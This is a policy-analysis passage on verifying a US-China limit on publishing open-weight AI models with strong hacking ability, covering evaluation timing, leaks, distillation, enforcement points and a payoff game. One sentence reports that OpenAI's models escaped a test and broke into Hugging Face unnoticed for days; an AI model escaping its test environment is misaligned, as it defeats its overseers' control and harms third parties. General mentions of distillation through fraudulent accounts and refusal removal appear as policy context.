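If a developer publishes weights for everyone, foreign governments can see them too. People waiting for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 could check the hosting sites for it. According to *GLM-5.3*, on 18 August Z.ai's Hugging Face page still listed nothing newer than GLM-5.2, and the Chinese site ModelScope had no record of the new model.

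Testing takes longer, but CAISI has managed it within weeks:

| Model (2026) | Weights published | CAISI's results |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 23 July, with UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | By 6 September | 17 September |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Such an evaluation could show whether a developer had exceeded a capability threshold, but only after the weights had been released.

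CAISI and UK AISI could report on Kimi K3 before its weights were released because Moonshot had already offered the model through its own service. But according to NIST, they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single 41-task benchmark. Testers without the weights also usually can't retrain a model as an attacker would. A two-week delay before publication would therefore give a foreign government early warning but not let it test the model fully.

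Even with access to the weights, two honest teams could disagree about a model. If Beijing's testers got Heron, the imaginary model from the worked example, to solve 28 of 100 hacking problems and CAISI's testers got it to solve 33, they would put it on opposite sides of a threshold of 30. The governments would need to agree beforehand on the problems, the methods for removing refusals and the computing budget. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "Our developers act responsibly" could become "No developer in our country has published a model that scores above 30 on this test."

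Shih and colleagues discuss verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the methods vary in maturity. A rule about publication could largely avoid the less mature methods, because each country can download the other's published models and test them. A promise about unpublished models would be much harder to check.

### Leaks and theft

Restricting a model to trusted users does not ensure that only they use it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, and a group of outsiders reportedly had access from its release. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), was not surprised because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that the outsiders gained access through a contractor's systems.

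The outsiders reportedly gained access to the service but not the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. A leak of weights is permanent. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. The risk of such a leak is a serious weakness in schemes that let credentialed researchers download a dangerous model. Letting them use the model on the developer's computers is safer, though less useful for some research.

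A company may not notice a theft immediately. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's employees did not know for several days. A thief who quietly copied files might go unnoticed for longer. Another government would then struggle to tell whether the developer had been careless, suffered a theft or arranged the leak.

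However, a state that cheated would probably do so mainly by allowing open releases, not by deliberately leaking models. A country gains users and influence from an open model when people know who made it, trust the files and expect updates, and an anonymous leak brings little of that. The breach that benefits a state most is also the easiest to see, so a rule could deter most deliberate cheating without detecting every leak. It would not stop a spy, a thief or an employee who believes that all weights should be public.

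### Renamed models and distillation

Someone can also publish a forbidden model under another name. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights works better, because light fine-tuning leaves most of them nearly unchanged. But a determined person can rewrite the weights in a different form so that the model still gives the same answers.

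Judging a model's origin from its answers alone is even harder. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before Z.ai confirmed that it was a version of GLM-5.3. A rule based on tested abilities would partly avoid this problem, since it would apply to any model that scores above the threshold, even one of unknown origin. But officials would still need to know whom to hold responsible.

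Distillation can spread a model's abilities without any weights leaving the developer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, puts the total at 44.8 million or more after a second disclosure in June (*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*). Operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba accounted for most of these exchanges. Both totals rest on Anthropic's own counts, which nobody else has verified.

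Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If their developers publish them, closed models will have helped to create open ones that criminals can use. Distillation may also be fast. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, and foreigners could not use Fable 5 for part of that time.

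It is less clear how much distillation shortens the lag. SCSP cautions that a narrower gap does not prove copying narrowed it. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, even though the three agencies think large-scale distillation continued throughout 2025.

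Distillation would be hard for a joint inspection system to check because the main evidence is in the American companies' logs. Those logs contain customers' private requests, and Beijing would have little reason to trust logs that Anthropic had selected. China has already accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But American companies can respond to distillation without an agreement. The three agencies recommend that the companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

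### Developers, hosts, clouds and chips

A limit is best enforced through developers because they can stop a release before it happens. The United States already has a pre-release review, which the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls nominally "voluntary," and China's temporary export rule requires companies to register. Either government could add a test and a waiting period. However, controls on its own developers would not cover a model that has already leaked or one made by a company elsewhere.

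Hosting sites could provide a second check. GLM-5.2's weights are on both Hugging Face, an American site, and ModelScope, a Chinese one, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), so both would have to cooperate. They could hold back very large new models until somebody had tested them, and remove copies of forbidden ones. That would stop many casual users, but people can also share files directly, as they did with Llama. A size limit would also miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking.

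Cloud providers rent out the processors that attackers need, and could check who their customers are. But an attacker who rents a single server to run GLM-5.3 looks much like an ordinary business. Checking every customer of that size would be expensive and would require providers in other countries to do the same. Cloud providers can more easily notice someone renting thousands of processors to train a new model or improve an old one.

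Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips. They aim to prevent superintelligence, so they want to control what people build. Publishing a finished model takes no special chips, so tracking chips would do little to detect it.

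Verifying a limit on more than publication would also demand a great deal from both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that inspectors would have to rule out both undeclared large-scale uses of a country's declared computing clusters and undeclared clusters that it could use for violations. A full account of what a cluster had done would contain a company's weights and algorithms, its most valuable secrets. A limit on publication alone would not need such an account, because each government could test its own developers' models in private.

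### An illustrative game

Good verification helps only if the countries have a reason to keep the rule. A simple game with invented numbers shows when they have one. The United States and China each decide whether to let a developer publish a strong model. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 5 from users and influence, and the other loses 2 because its users switch to the rival's model. If both do, each gets 3. If either country publishes, misuse also lowers each country's payoff by c, since criminals everywhere can download the model.

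The first result in each cell is America's and the second is China's:

| | China holds back | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −2 − c, 5 − c |
| **US publishes** | 5 − c, −2 − c | 3 − c, 3 − c |

If c is below 3, both countries do better when both publish than when neither does, so they have no reason to want a rule. At c = 2, for example, each gets 1 instead of 0.

If c is between 3 and 5, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better under a rule, but each gains by breaking it. At c = 4, for example, each gets 0 if both hold back and −1 if both publish, but a country that publishes while the other holds back gets 1.

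At c = 4, any penalty worth more than 1 point removes the temptation to publish if the other side is certain to detect the breach, as it would be with a public release. The game also repeats, because developers keep producing new models. A country that publishes alone gains 1 point the first time, but loses 1 point in every later round if its rival then publishes too.

If c is above 5, neither country wants to publish as long as the other holds back. At c = 6, for example, publishing alone gives −1, while holding back gives 0. The rule then holds without a penalty if each side trusts the other to follow it. But a country that expects its rival to publish will still publish, because the misuse will happen anyway and it would lose users by holding back.

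The game also shows how much trust is necessary. If p is the probability that the other country will hold back, then holding back is the better choice when

p > 5 / c

The more a country fears misuse (a higher c), the less sure it needs to be that its rival will keep to the limit. It must be at least 83 per cent sure at c = 6, but only 50 per cent sure at c = 10 and 25 per cent sure at c = 20.

Trust was low in September 2026, when Bessent said that the United States needed to develop more open-source models to counter China, as ABC News reports. A Chinese official who heard that would not have put p very high. But open releases in both countries do not prove that their governments think c is small, because in this game both countries would also publish if c were 4 and they had no rule, or if c were 8 and they distrusted each other.

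The real choice is less symmetrical, because America's strongest models are already closed and it would lose less than China by holding back. The two governments may also disagree about c, and neither knows its true value.

### When a third country publishes

Now suppose a third country publishes an equally good model whatever the United States and China do. Misuse then lowers the payoff to each of them by c in every case. A country that holds back gets −2 − c, while one that publishes gets 3 − c, assuming that publishing alongside others still brings 3. Publishing is better by 5 points however large c is, so the two countries would abandon the rule even if they trusted each other completely.

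A weaker third-country model would do less damage to the rule. Suppose it causes a quarter of the misuse and takes half a point's worth of users from each country that holds back. If the United States and China both hold back, each gets −0.5 − c/4. If one of them breaks the rule, it gets 5 − c, as before. If the two governments trust each other, the rule now holds when c is above about 7.3, instead of 5. It can survive only if both governments fear the stronger model considerably more than the weaker one.

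Several developers outside the US and China could eventually publish a model above the limit. Mistral AI in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, LG in South Korea and Cohere in Canada have all published model weights. In hacking, their open models are probably further behind the closed frontier than GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model when CAISI tested it. CAISI and Barry estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by four to seven months, so that is roughly the minimum lag for these developers. How much further behind they are is uncertain, and it determines how long a rule between two countries would last. If they were a year behind, a limit set at today's frontier would work for about a year before one of them could publish a model above it.

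Developers outside the United States and China might catch up faster than their past models suggest. A developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi can start from a published Chinese model, as Singapore's national programme did with Qwen, or train on the outputs of closed American models. If the United States and China stopped publishing strong models, a third country would also have more to gain by attracting those models' users.

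Most developers outside China probably depend on American chips, so Washington could make continued supply conditional on following the limit. A new Security Council resolution could oblige every UN member to control releases, but France has a veto and would have to accept a limit on its own leading developer. Zheng suggests a slower route through the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the United States and China could press for clearer duties on states to prevent misuse. That might build support for a binding rule, but it would not stop a release next year.

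### Models that are already public

No rule can withdraw GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or the other models that people have already downloaded. These models will also become more capable, as GLM-5.3 shows. It has the same design as GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Z.ai said that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages of training after a model's main run on text. In the Japanese government's tests, those gains more than doubled the model's ability to build exploits.

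GLM-5.2 had been public since June under a licence that lets anyone modify it. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai has also published slime, the software framework it uses for this kind of training. So even if Beijing had stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3, another company could have tried to build a similar model from GLM-5.2. It would have needed suitable practice tasks, skilled engineers and a lot of computing power, which a well-funded developer could obtain but most criminals could not.

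A capability limit could address part of this problem if it treated an improved version as a new model, whoever had made the original. A company in either country that trained GLM-5.3 further would then have to test the result before publishing it. The limit would not stop a gang that improved the model and never published it. Cloud providers might notice a large training run, but not a small one that only removed the model's refusals.

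Existing models will become less useful for hacking as software owners fix the flaws these models can exploit. Biological knowledge does not go out of date in the same way, so governments would need other defences against its misuse for as long as people keep copies of the weights.
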